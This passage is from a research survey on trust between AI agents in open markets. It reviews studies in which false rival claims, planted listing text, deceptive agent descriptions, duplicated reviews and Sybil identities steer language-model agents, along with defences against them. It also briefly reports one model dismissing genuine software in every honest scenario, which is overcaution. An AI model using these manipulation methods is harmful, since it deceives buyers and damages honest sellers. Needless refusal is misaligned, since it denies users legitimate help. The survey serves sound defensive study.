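where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An agent that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 80% of false ones has a d′ of 0.44. An agent that accepts only 30% and 5% has a d′ of 1.12, so it discriminates better, although it rejects most of the valid corrections. An agent that rejects everything avoids all manipulation but can't learn from anyone.

Of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested, only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five models gave in more readily and four discriminated less well. Telling the models to change an answer only for good, checkable reasons mostly changed how readily they gave in, and improved discrimination in only one model. These disputes were about facts, but a complaint that cites an order the reader can't look up relies on the same kind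 of support.

A fixed rule about whom to trust avoids these judgements, but it applies whether or not the speaker is telling the truth. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, sent the inhabitants of a simulated mining settlement one false message about a load of ore that didn't exist. Inhabitants with a trust setting of +0.6 towards the sender believed it, and made between 837 and 961 futile attempts per run to act on it. Inhabitants with a setting of −0.5 rejected it and made none, but they would have rejected a true message from that sender too.

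The inhabitants in this experiment were rule-based programs, not language models, and couldn't learn from failed attempts. In a separate test, the programs tried about 40 times to use a resource that another inhabitant had reserved, while DeepSeek V4 Flash tried one to three times. The 900 or so futile attempts therefore don't reliably show how much a language model would lose by believing the same message.

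In another experiment by Marsden and colleagues, a rule-based tribunal had to find out who had caused a series of mine collapses, all of them sabotage. When it had no readable physical evidence but could consult the inhabitants' beliefs about matters such as poor maintenance, it blamed innocent inhabitants in 60 of 102 cases and left 42 unexplained. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 unexplained. With truthful eyewitnesses added, it named the real saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, and no verdict that relied on an eyewitness named the wrong culprit. A procedure that has to find a culprit can therefore turn weak background beliefs into false accusations even when nobody lies.

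### Learning from a record

If a speaker has made many reports, a listener can check how often those reports were right. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested how 13 models use this information in 500 scenarios where two sources contradicted each other about a fact, such as an item's location or a meeting's schedule. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed. If there are only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so a careful listener would always side with the better source.

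The table covers six of the models. Its last two columns give the change in a model's choices in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of reports having separate evidence instead of shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
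| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't depend on reliability at all. Asking a model which source is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether its choices will reflect the answer.

Some models made more use of sources' records when given help. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts, including each source's record, raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points. Organising those facts in a ledger and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. Zhang and colleagues supplied accurate records in every scenario, but in a market of strangers a speaker's record may itself consist of reports that someone could have faked.

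Two other studies examine how agents rely on partners, which is closer to the purchasing agent's decision. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how seldom an agent paid to check a partner's work. Four agents each knew one part of a four-part password, and they could escape from a room only if one of them submitted the whole password. An agent could spend a coin to check another part. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, but if no agent submitted a password, a random agent died. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a partner whose answers Chen scripted. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

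| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With an always reliable partner | After the partner failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to trust a reliable partner, cutting their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. After a single early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with a stranger, while Sonnet's average didn't change. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the partner that had failed, whereas Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake.

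The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 24% after two failures further apart. If models react to accusations as they do to failures, a liar could do more damage with a burst of complaints than with the same number spread over several months. Chen didn't test this, since the agents inferred the partner's failures from the game and never heard gossip. Each condition that involved memory also had only five or ten runs.

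Constant suspicion also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody submitted a password.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what it costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios with known costs and probabilities so they could calculate the best decision at each of three stages. Models chose whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B.

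The models usually responded to evidence in the right direction but often bought too much protection. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner wasn't worth the price, Sonnet 5 bought the test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046. Buying unnecessary tests would be expensive in the x402 market, where an evaluation can cost far more than the purchase.

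All the evidence about partners in Chu and Huang's scenarios was true, so their results show how well models use honest reports. An agent that can't tell which reports are honest has a harder task.

### When many voices agree

The agents in ALIGN could compare gossip with their own dealings. A buyer without that experience may instead look at how many others agree, a tendency psychologists call social proof.

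*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests whether models count copies of a report as extra evidence. It uses two kinds of false claims about invented people, 80 of each, so it is closer to gossip than most of this research. The models saw each claim either alone or in up to ten reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, they almost never accepted a claim. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story did not change this. The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and that model also treated identical reports differently from differently worded ones. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so repetition could add little.

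*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for exact copies, which most of the models in its experiments discounted heavily. But a liar can use a language model to write five differently worded versions of a complaint as easily as copying it, and a model that discounts only identical text would treat them as reports from five separate witnesses.

Models can weigh reports better if they are told where each one came from. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the same report twice, its choices changed by 2 points. They changed by 6 points when a second speaker passed on the same evidence, and by 59 points when a second speaker had separate evidence. GPT-5.4 also responded strongly to separate evidence, though it largely ignored the sources' past accuracy.

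A liar can exploit this strength, because readers often can't check a report's origin either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also finds that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a report, even when nothing confirms it. If Alder's owner uses five accounts to post complaints about Birch, each mentioning a different order, a model that carefully counts sources may count five. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that telling models to be stricter can also make them give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

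Agreement among honest agents can also mislead. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed, which contained true fragments that suggested a false rumour. The group accepted the rumour more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge model that could read the original material. Each agent had drawn its own conclusion, but from the same evidence. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model also tend to make the same errors. Asking ten such agents about Birch may add little to asking one.

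Repeating invented claims across reviews can move a product far up a language model's ranking. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They took the product that a model ranked last in its category and inserted invented claims about its features into existing reviews. Altering a fifth of the reviews raised the product 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 18 with Qwen3.5, while altering all of them raised it 40 and 44 places, respectively. Even generic praise that mentioned no feature improved the product's ranking.

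Hou and colleagues' defence uses a model to extract concrete claims from the reviews and merge those with the same meaning. The model that ranks the products receives the merged claims without the number of reviewers who made each one. Under this defence, altering all the reviews raised the product by only 14 places with GPT-5.5 and 16 with Qwen3.5. An invented claim still helped the product, but repeating it in more reviews added little.

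The defence also discards real evidence. If five separate customers complain about the same fault, the ranking model counts their complaints as one. In the earlier example, that would leave the purchasing agent's estimate at 25% when the right answer was 96%. Merging claims is sensible if most repetition is fake, but it makes honest customers less useful to one another. Hou and colleagues tested the method on false praise for products, so it remains unknown how well it handles false accusations against agents.

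### Telling real reviews from fake ones

Buyers wouldn't need to merge reviews if they could recognise the fake ones. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, using 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. They prompted o1 to use typos, slang and uneven sentence lengths, to match real reviews.

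A group of 288 people in the United Kingdom correctly classified 50.8% of the reviews as real or fake, about as well as guessing. Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 35.6% and 50%, with an average confidence of 86%. The people identified 35.8% of the fakes and the models 9% on average, mainly because most of the models labelled nearly every review real. Grok-3 labelled every review real, and o1 identified about 1% of the fakes it had written. DeepSeek-R1 identified the most fakes, at 31%, but also labelled 61% of the real reviews fake.

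Fifty reviews is a small sample, and newer models may do better. The test may also be the wrong one for a market of AI agents, because Meng and colleagues counted a review as fake if a model wrote it, and honest agents also use models to write reviews. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag a true complaint about Birch along with a false one. The buyer needs to know whether the reviewer really dealt with Birch and who controls the reviewer's account, and can't learn either from the wording of a review.

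Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy purchase verification to prevent mass fraud. Verification would stop Alder's owner from reviewing Birch without hiring it. It would do less against false praise of Alder, since the owner can buy Alder's service and get most of the money back.

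## False claims about a rival in the descriptions agents read

Alder's owner has written in Alder's listing that two marketplaces suspended Birch, and purchase verification does not check that claim. If the purchasing agent believes the claim, Birch loses the job however good its ratings are.

### How an agent picks from a catalogue

Agents find software packages, tools, products and other agents in catalogues. An entry usually contains structured fields, such as the version number, the latest release date and the number of downloads, and a description that the publisher writes freely. A search returns a few entries that fit the task, and a program pastes them into the model's input. The platform records which account published each description, but the model tends to treat the description as fact.

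An entry that describes another agent is often an agent card, a file that the agent's provider puts online. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how this works under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out work, downloads the cards of several candidates. It puts their names, descriptions and skill lists into its model's input and decides which agent to call, without human review. A provider can sign its card cryptographically, but a signature only proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it.

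Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed early on that sellers could exploit such text. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, they steered the recommendations of Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and the choice of plugins by GPT-4 and Claude 3. Their web page attacks relied mainly on hidden instructions to the model, but with plugins, highly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors were enough. They noted that a language model that reads several pages together may ignore a site because another site calls it unsafe, while sellers had no clear way to push a competitor down in ordinary search results. They also saw no obvious line between marketing and manipulation, since drawing one might mean deciding whether each persuasive sentence is true.

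### One false sentence

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested an attack that consisted of a single sentence. An agent had to install one of two software packages, and the structured fields favoured the honest one. In one pair, the honest package had a release 14 months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The other package's description contained a false statement about the honest package, for example that its developers had stopped working on it. The publisher wrote this in its own entry under its own account, without impersonating anyone, breaking into any system or giving the agent instructions.

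The main test set had 24 pairs from the PyPI, npm, Go and crates.io package ecosystems. Each pair came in three versions, which differed in how strongly the structured fields favoured the honest package. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the rival in all 72 cases, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did so in 59. Neither model chose the rival in 180 control trials without the false sentence.

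Louck and colleagues then ran the test on thirteen more models, and the attack succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions. Mistral Nemo chose the rival in 63 of 72 cases and Grok 4.3 in three. GPT-5.5 never chose it in 24 cases, but Claude Opus 5 did in 10 of 24, a higher rate than four of the smaller models. A buyer therefore can't rely on a larger or newer model to resist the attack. Asking a model which package it would choose also doesn't reliably predict which one it will install. When gpt-oss-120b had to call an installation tool instead of answering in prose, the attack's overall success rate hardly changed, but the model's choice differed in 26% of the cases.

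The attack works best when the claim is about something the catalogue doesn't record. The registries in the study have no field for whether a developer plans to abandon a package, so the agent has nothing to check the claim against. When Louck and colleagues told Gemini to decide by the release date and the deprecation flag, the attack still succeeded in 45 of 72 cases. In some replies, the model quoted both dates correctly and then chose the older package because of the false claim. But in a shopping test where the agent had to decide by star ratings, claims that disputed the meaning of the ratings changed only 4 of 59 choices.

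Claims about stock are harder to check than star ratings. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, another study of shopping agents, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had merchants make false claims, such as that a cheaper product was discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it. A Gemini Flash-Lite model recommended the expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Given the same scenarios, gpt-oss-120b switched to the expensive product in 39 of the 75 where it would otherwise have chosen the cheaper one. Alder's claim that other marketplaces suspended Birch is also hard to check, because the purchasing agent's catalogue has no field for suspensions.

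### Evidence instead of instructions

A planted claim differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should treat only as data. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages and product listings, but a false statement about a competitor contains no command. The model is meant to use descriptions as evidence, so it uses the false statement that way too.

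In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid text in the code of web pages, where a model would read it but people wouldn't see it. Gemini 3 Flash recommended a product in 2.3% of cases when the hidden text told it to, and in 18.2% when the text presented invented evidence for the product. In the shopping study by Louck and colleagues, false claims worked on all seventeen Google models, including some that resisted injected instructions. They worked on a model from another company only 1.2% of the time, so training can probably produce resistance, though a buyer can't easily tell whether a given model has it.

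The damage to an honest seller can be large. Suppose Birch would win every comparison on the evidence, and its potential customers use the thirteen models in equal numbers. If the rates from the package test applied, Birch would lose nearly half its jobs because of one sentence in Alder's listing. Alder's owner doesn't need to pay reviewers or create accounts, and every agent that retrieves the listing reads the sentence.

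Birch could retaliate with a false claim about Alder. Nestaas and colleagues found that such a contest can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. They asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four products and varied how many of the sellers manipulated the model. An honest seller gained recommendations by joining in, no matter how many others were already doing so. But the sellers as a group got fewer recommendations than if all had stayed honest, partly because Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several attacks. These attacks relied on hidden instructions, but effective lies about competitors would give sellers the same incentive.

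### Checks that give the right answer and miss the lie

Existing defences check where a piece of text came from, how much it influenced the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user. Louck and colleagues examined twelve such defences closely and found that each correctly applies its own test and still lets the false claim about a rival through.

An origin check tests whether information came from an authorised source. CaMeL does this by tracking where each value in an agent's action originated. The rival package's name came from the registry, the proper source for package names. A stricter policy could accept only names that the user supplied, but a user who asks for "a suitable package" hasn't named one. In the tests, CaMeL's strict policy blocked every attack by refusing every request, and its permissive policy blocked none.

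AttriGuard measures the influence of a piece of outside text by weakening it and checking whether the model's decision changes. But a description should influence the choice between two products, so influence alone doesn't reveal a lie. AttriGuard stopped 7 of 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed 24 of 348 honest selections.

Task Shield looks for instructions that don't contribute to the user's goal. A planted claim contains no instruction, and installing a package is what the user wanted.

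A simpler idea is to tell the model who is speaking. Louck and colleagues tried several versions of this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The last column gives the share of choices between real npm packages that changed.

| What the agent received | Successful attacks | Honest selections changed |
|---|---|---|
| The original descriptions | 72 of 72 | – |
| Each description labelled as its publisher's statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
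| The label and a warning that nobody had checked the statements | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| The suspect sentence, with a note not to base the choice on it | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| The description without the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| No descriptions | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

The label did not help. The model would repeat that the publisher "states" something and then reason as if it were established fact. The note on the suspect sentence worked much better, but in at least one of the three failures the model mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package. A cryptographic signature can backfire in a similar way. With a valid signature attached, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

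### The standing check

Louck and colleagues propose a different test, which is whether the speaker has standing. A speaker has standing if its verified identity entitles it to make the claim about that subject. A platform can often check this even when it cannot check whether the claim is true.

Take the sentence in Alder's listing. The platform's records show who spoke, namely Alder. A language model then extracts the rest from the text: the subject is Birch, the kind of claim is whether a marketplace has suspended it, and the asserted value is that two have. Write s for the speaker, u for the subject, p for the kind of claim and A(p) for the parties that the platform authorises to make claims of that kind. The claim is admissible if

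s = u or s ∈ A(p)

Alder's claim that marketplaces have suspended Birch fails the check because Alder isn't Birch, and no platform would authorise a competitor to announce suspensions. The system deletes that sentence before the purchasing agent decides. It keeps Alder's promise to check every figure twice, because Alder is describing itself. The check doesn't test whether a claim is true, so it would delete the sentence about Birch even if the marketplaces really had suspended Birch.

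The rule is a simple comparison, but the extraction can go wrong. For extraction, Louck and colleagues used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that took no part in choosing the packages. It flagged all 72 false claims, as expected, because the researchers had written each one to be about a competitor. The 645 pairs of real entries from npm and Amazon were a more informative test, and it flagged six of them, or 0.9%. Three of the five npm flags were real statements about another package, such as a claim to be faster than the package it replaces. The other two came from confusion over names. None of the five statements had affected the agent's choice.

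A second model flagged a similar share of the pairs. Together the two models flagged eight pairs, but they agreed on only two of them, so a single flag is weak evidence against a publisher. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains an attack and the check catches every attack. Out of 10,000 pairs, it would flag 10 attacks and about 93 honest entries. That is acceptable if a flag only leads the platform to remove a sentence from the publisher's description, but a platform that suspended publishers over flags would mostly punish honest ones.

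### What the check achieves

When the check is used as a gate, it runs first, and the system removes a sentence only from entries that fail. Without a defence, 131 of 144 attacks succeeded across Gemini and gpt-oss-120b. The gate stopped 130 of those 131 and changed none of 348 honest selections, since it removed text from only three of those pairs. It added 13% to the cost of a decision. In the one attack that still succeeded, the publisher had added a second sentence about its own package, which the rule allows.

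The gate matters because removing sentences often deletes innocent text too. Without it, a model searched every entry for suspect sentences, and the removals changed 0.9% of gpt-oss-120b's honest selections and 2.6% of Gemini's. Louck and colleagues read the twelve changed choices and judged four worse, two better and six neutral. Publishers that lost any text kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average. About half of the removed passages that the researchers inspected were publishers' innocent statements about their own products.

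On the thirteen other models, 44 of the 426 successful attacks (10.3%) still worked after the sentence was removed. The claim did not cause all of these, since some models still chose the rival when they saw no description, and one repeatedly mistook the earlier of two dates for the later. After allowing for this, Louck and colleagues attribute about seven percentage points to the text that remained. They had predicted that the attack would still work on at most one model, but it worked on seven.

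They also tested attackers who knew how the check works. An automated attacker wrote 30 templates, and 27 of them got past both the check and a simpler companion test. But most were so vague that they no longer persuaded the agent, and the 29 templates that reached a decision test changed only 6 of 348 choices. Attributing the lie to an unnamed third party kept 94% of its effect, but the check caught it every time. In these tests, a claim hurt the competitor only if it was about the competitor, which is what the check detects. A more inventive attacker may still find wording that is both persuasive and hard to parse.

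### True warnings

The standing check doesn't test whether a claim is true, so it also removes true claims made by competitors. If a developer finds a security flaw in another package and mentions it in their own package's description, the check removes the warning. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that platforms authorise recognised security teams to make such claims. A platform that doesn't do this will suppress useful warnings, and someone has to decide who belongs on each list of authorised teams.

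Removing a true claim about a rival does more harm when only competitors would disclose it. If two marketplaces did suspend Birch but keep their decisions private, Alder may be the only source willing to mention the suspensions. Removing Alder's sentence then protects a bad service and weakens the incentive to behave well, whereas removing a false accusation would strengthen that incentive.

The rule also doesn't carry over easily from listings to gossip. Gossip is about someone else, so a strict standing check would delete nearly everything on the agents' message board, including the complaint about the three missing figures. A platform could authorise verified customers to describe jobs they ordered, but Alder's owner could then order one small job from Birch and post false claims about it. A standing check limits who can attack whom and requires an attacker to make at least one purchase,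 but the platform would still need some way to test whether customers' reports are true.

### Descriptions that mislead a planner

A false description can also harm agents when its publisher wins no business from it. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a planner splits a task among specialised worker agents, using their descriptions to judge what each can do. A new worker's description enters the planner's input when somebody registers the worker, before any user makes a request, and stays there for every later task.

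In the most damaging test, Yu and colleagues added text to the description of a database worker that made the web-search worker seem unsuitable. The share of tasks in which the planner used the web-search worker fell from 60.38% to 3.77%, and the system's success rate on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. The database worker still functioned normally, so someone watching only what workers do would find nothing wrong with it. Such an attack works even if the planner never calls the worker whose description contains the added text. In a second system, OWL, the same attack lowered success from 68.63% to 46%.

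Their defence, DescGuard, lets a description make claims only about the worker it names. When a worker registers, a language model removes emphasis, keeps only statements about that worker's functions, inputs, outputs and conditions of use, and rewrites them in neutral terms. A second model checks each step. With DescGuard on, the planner again used the web worker in 56.60% of tasks, and success returned to 84.31%. On clean descriptions, success with DescGuard was 82.35%, so the defence did little harm to honest workers.

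DescGuard is stricter than the standing check. It has no list of authorised speakers, and it deletes sweeping boasts as well as remarks about others. This would affect many honest publishers. In a sample of 32,000 descriptions from three agent marketplaces, 23% to 36% of those on each marketplace contained material outside the four permitted categories. Because such material is common, a manipulative description doesn't stand out, and a platform can't simply ban everyone who writes one.

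### False claims about oneself

Neither defence tests whether an agent's claims about itself are true. If Alder says that it checks every figure twice, DescGuard would only restate the claim in more neutral language. Louck and colleagues point out that ToolHijacker, the strongest published attack on tool selection, exploits this gap, because the text it plants describes the attacker's own tool.

Sellers' agents may exaggerate even if their owners don't plan to deceive. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated markets in which language models wrote descriptions of tools competing for buyers. With one of the five seller models, the final descriptions made several times as many unsupported claims about a tool's output as the vendors' originals. With the other four, the descriptions stayed close to the originals. An honest seller may therefore face exaggerated claims from competitors, depending on which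 model they use.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took a first look at how common such text is in live agent cards. They checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people rated 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. In the malicious card, the provider of a cryptocurrency-analysis agent wrote, among ordinary marketing, that its agent should be the top recommendation in its field. Because so few cards were online, these figures are weak evidence of how common such text would be in a mature market.

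Language models can screen cards before an orchestrator reads them, but their accuracy varies widely. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had rated suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged about 129 harmless cards. On 260 artificial cards with planted manipulation, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. These models judged only the wording. A calm, specific and false account of an agent's abilities might pass them all, and only a trial job or an honest customer's report would expose it.

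A seller can also spread its claims outside catalogues, across web pages that seem to belong to others. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the search results with pages that promoted a chosen product or service. The rate at which models recommended it ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assumed that the attacker's pages were already among the top results, and getting them there may be harder. Prompting models to scrutinise and compare sources lowered the rate for all three models that received the prompt, but only to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

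The model that resisted fake sources was also unhelpful when the sources were genuine. In ten further scenarios, users asked which add-on, or skill, to install for an AI agent, and three fake sources recommended an invented one. GPT-5.4 mini gave the installation command all ten times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten times. But when the search results were genuine, Claude failed to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios, and in eight it dismissed the real software or its add-ons. An honest but unfamiliar provider would get no business from such a model, even with a good record.

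The number of apparently separate sources mattered most. Extra copies of one fake institutional page made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one fake source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three, such as an institute, a news site and a forum. The same attacker controlled all three sources, so a standing check can't help unless it can identify who is behind each one.

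## Fake identities and the scoring rules that resist them

John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that participants in an open network generally can't find out for themselves whether several identities have the same owner. He considered a computer that knows the others only through the messages they send. Anyone can send messages under a new name, so one party can send the same messages that many separate parties would.

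The computer could give each identity a test that uses up a resource, such as a hard calculation with a deadline. Douceur proved that such tests offer weak protection. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so a party with a thousand times as much computing power can pass the test under a thousand identities. The tests also have to run at the same time, or the party can take them one after another under as many names as it likes. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority that issues identities can rule out the attack.

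Some designers try instead to make identities harder to create. Traupman describes schemes in which a new user has to use computing time or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. CAPTCHAs are no use in a market where the honest participants are also programs, and requiring computing time has the weakness that Douceur identified. Researchers have therefore also looked for scoring rules that remain useful when an owner can have any number of identities.

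### How Sybil identities raise a score

Scoring rules work on a reputation graph, a map of who has vouched for whom. Each node is an identity. An arrow from one identity to another has a weight, such as a rating or the total amount the first has paid the second. The rule gives each node a number based on the graph.

Suppose a graph has five nodes: three buyers and two translation services, Alder and Birch. Two buyers vouch for Birch and one vouches for Alder, each with weight 1. If the rule counts votes, Birch leads 2 to 1. Alder's owner then creates three Sybil buyers that vouch for Alder, and Alder leads 4 to 2.

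PageRank, the rule behind Google's early search results, gives more weight to endorsements from well-regarded nodes. A node's score is the share of time that a walker moving around the graph spends there. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing arrow with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps to a random node. If a node has no outgoing arrows, the walker always jumps. EigenTrust, which computer scientists designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, is similar, but its jumps lead only to identities that the designers trust in advance, which in this example are the three real buyers.

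| Graph | Votes for Alder and Birch | PageRank-type scores | EigenTrust scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Sybil identities | 1 and 2 | 24% and 35% | 15% and 30% |
| Three Sybils vouch for Alder | 4 and 2 | 33% and 20% | 15% and 30% |
| Alder also vouches for the Sybils | 4 and 2 | 39% and 9% | 26% and 19% |

Sybils that nobody vouches for have no effect on EigenTrust scores, because the walker never reaches them. But Alder has one real endorsement, so the walker sometimes reaches it. Once Alder and its Sybils vouch for each other, the walker tends to go back and forth between them. It returns to Alder after two steps with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so each arrival leads to 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8 visits on average instead of one. A single Sybil would have the same effect on Alder's score as three.

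### The limits of impartial scores

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that this weakness affects a very large class of rules, which they call symmetric. Scores under a symmetric rule depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the nodes' names, so two nodes that swap names also swap scores. Vote counts and PageRank are symmetric, and most people would probably consider such rules impartial.

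A rule is rank-Sybil-proof if extra identities can never help an owner catch up with a node that ranked above it. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule has this property, except rules that give every node the same score.

To prove this, suppose Birch ranks above Alder. Alder's owner creates a Sybil copy of every node in the graph, including Birch, and draws the same arrows among the copies. If every node swapped names with its copy, the pattern of arrows would stay the same, so a symmetric rule must give Birch and its copy the same score. Alder's owner controls that copy and so now has a node that scores as high as Birch.

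A program could copy a whole market from a public record of ratings. Loiseau's lecture notes, *Network Economics* (2016), also give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is rank-Sybil-proof even if the owner can add only one identity. Another result in the notes is that if a rule is symmetric and an additional endorsement never lowers its recipient's rank, then in some graph an agent can improve its own rank without Sybils, by misreporting what it thinks of others.

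The theorem doesn't establish how many resources an attack takes or how much the attacker gains, and it doesn't apply to asymmetric rules, which treat some identities as special. A rule must be asymmetric to be safe, but asymmetry isn't enough. EigenTrust is asymmetric because its designers choose the trusted identities, yet the table shows Alder's owner beating it with a few Sybils.

### Scores that start from the buyer's own contacts

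A more promising approach computes a separate score for each buyer, starting from the identities that buyer already trusts. Suppose the purchasing agent has long used a freight service and gives it a trust capacity of 5. The freight service gives Birch a capacity of 4 and Alder, after one small job, a capacity of 1. Alder's owner adds 100 Sybils and connects them to Alder and to one another with arrows of capacity 1,000.

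We can treat each arrow as a pipe that carries at most its capacity. A node's max-flow score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the buyer. Birch's score is 4. Alder and each Sybil score 1, because everything that reaches them must pass through the one pipe from the freight service to Alder. In general, the maximum flow to a node equals the capacity of the minimum cut, the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the node from the buyer. Alder's owner can widen the pipes behind the cut, but that doesn't change the flow across it.

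Max-flow's guarantee against fake identities differs for single scores, rankings and totals. For single scores, Loiseau notes that max-flow is value-Sybil-proof, meaning that none of an owner's identities can score higher than the owner would with only one.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say max-flow is also rank-Sybil-proof, but Loiseau says it isn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts Alder with 3 and Birch with 2. Alder has subcontracted work to Birch and vouches for it with 2, so Birch scores 2 + 2 = 4 and Alder scores 3. Alder's owner then moves the endorsement of Birch to a second identity that nobody trusts. No flow can reach Birch through that identity, so Birch drops to 2 and Alder, still at 3, now outranks it. Stannat and colleagues argue that no Sybil can score higher than the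 attacker, but this establishes the guarantee only for individual scores.

The most serious problem is the combined score of an owner's identities. In the freight example, Alder and its 100 Sybils each score 1, for a total of 101. If buyers decide separately how much to prepay each identity, the owner can collect 101, although a single link with a capacity of 1 supports all the scores. Stannat and colleagues compare the combined score with the score the owner would have if the identities were merged into one node. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the owner adds Sybils. Here the ratio is 101 to 1, and another hundred Sybils would raise it to 201 to 1.

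A rule can prevent this by making identities behind the same link share a score. Stannat and colleagues prove that attacks can't be strongly beneficial under conditions that include two limits. Sybils attached side by side to one attacker must not score more in total than a single Sybil, and the total score of a chain of Sybils must stay finite however long the chain gets. Many rules based on random walks meet these limits. MeritRank, a 2022 scheme for online organisations that reward their contributors, applies the same idea by reducing trust with each step away from the evaluator, and again for identities that the evaluator can reach only through one other identity.

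Sharing can also lower the scores of honest agents. If the freight service recommends two excellent translators, each may score lower than if it had recommended only one. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that their limits give some honest agents less credit than they have earned. Limiting the total score also doesn't necessarily limit what an attacker can obtain. Scores under a personalised version of PageRank never add up to more than 1, but an attacker can still use a Sybil to take a larger share, as Alder did under EigenTrust.

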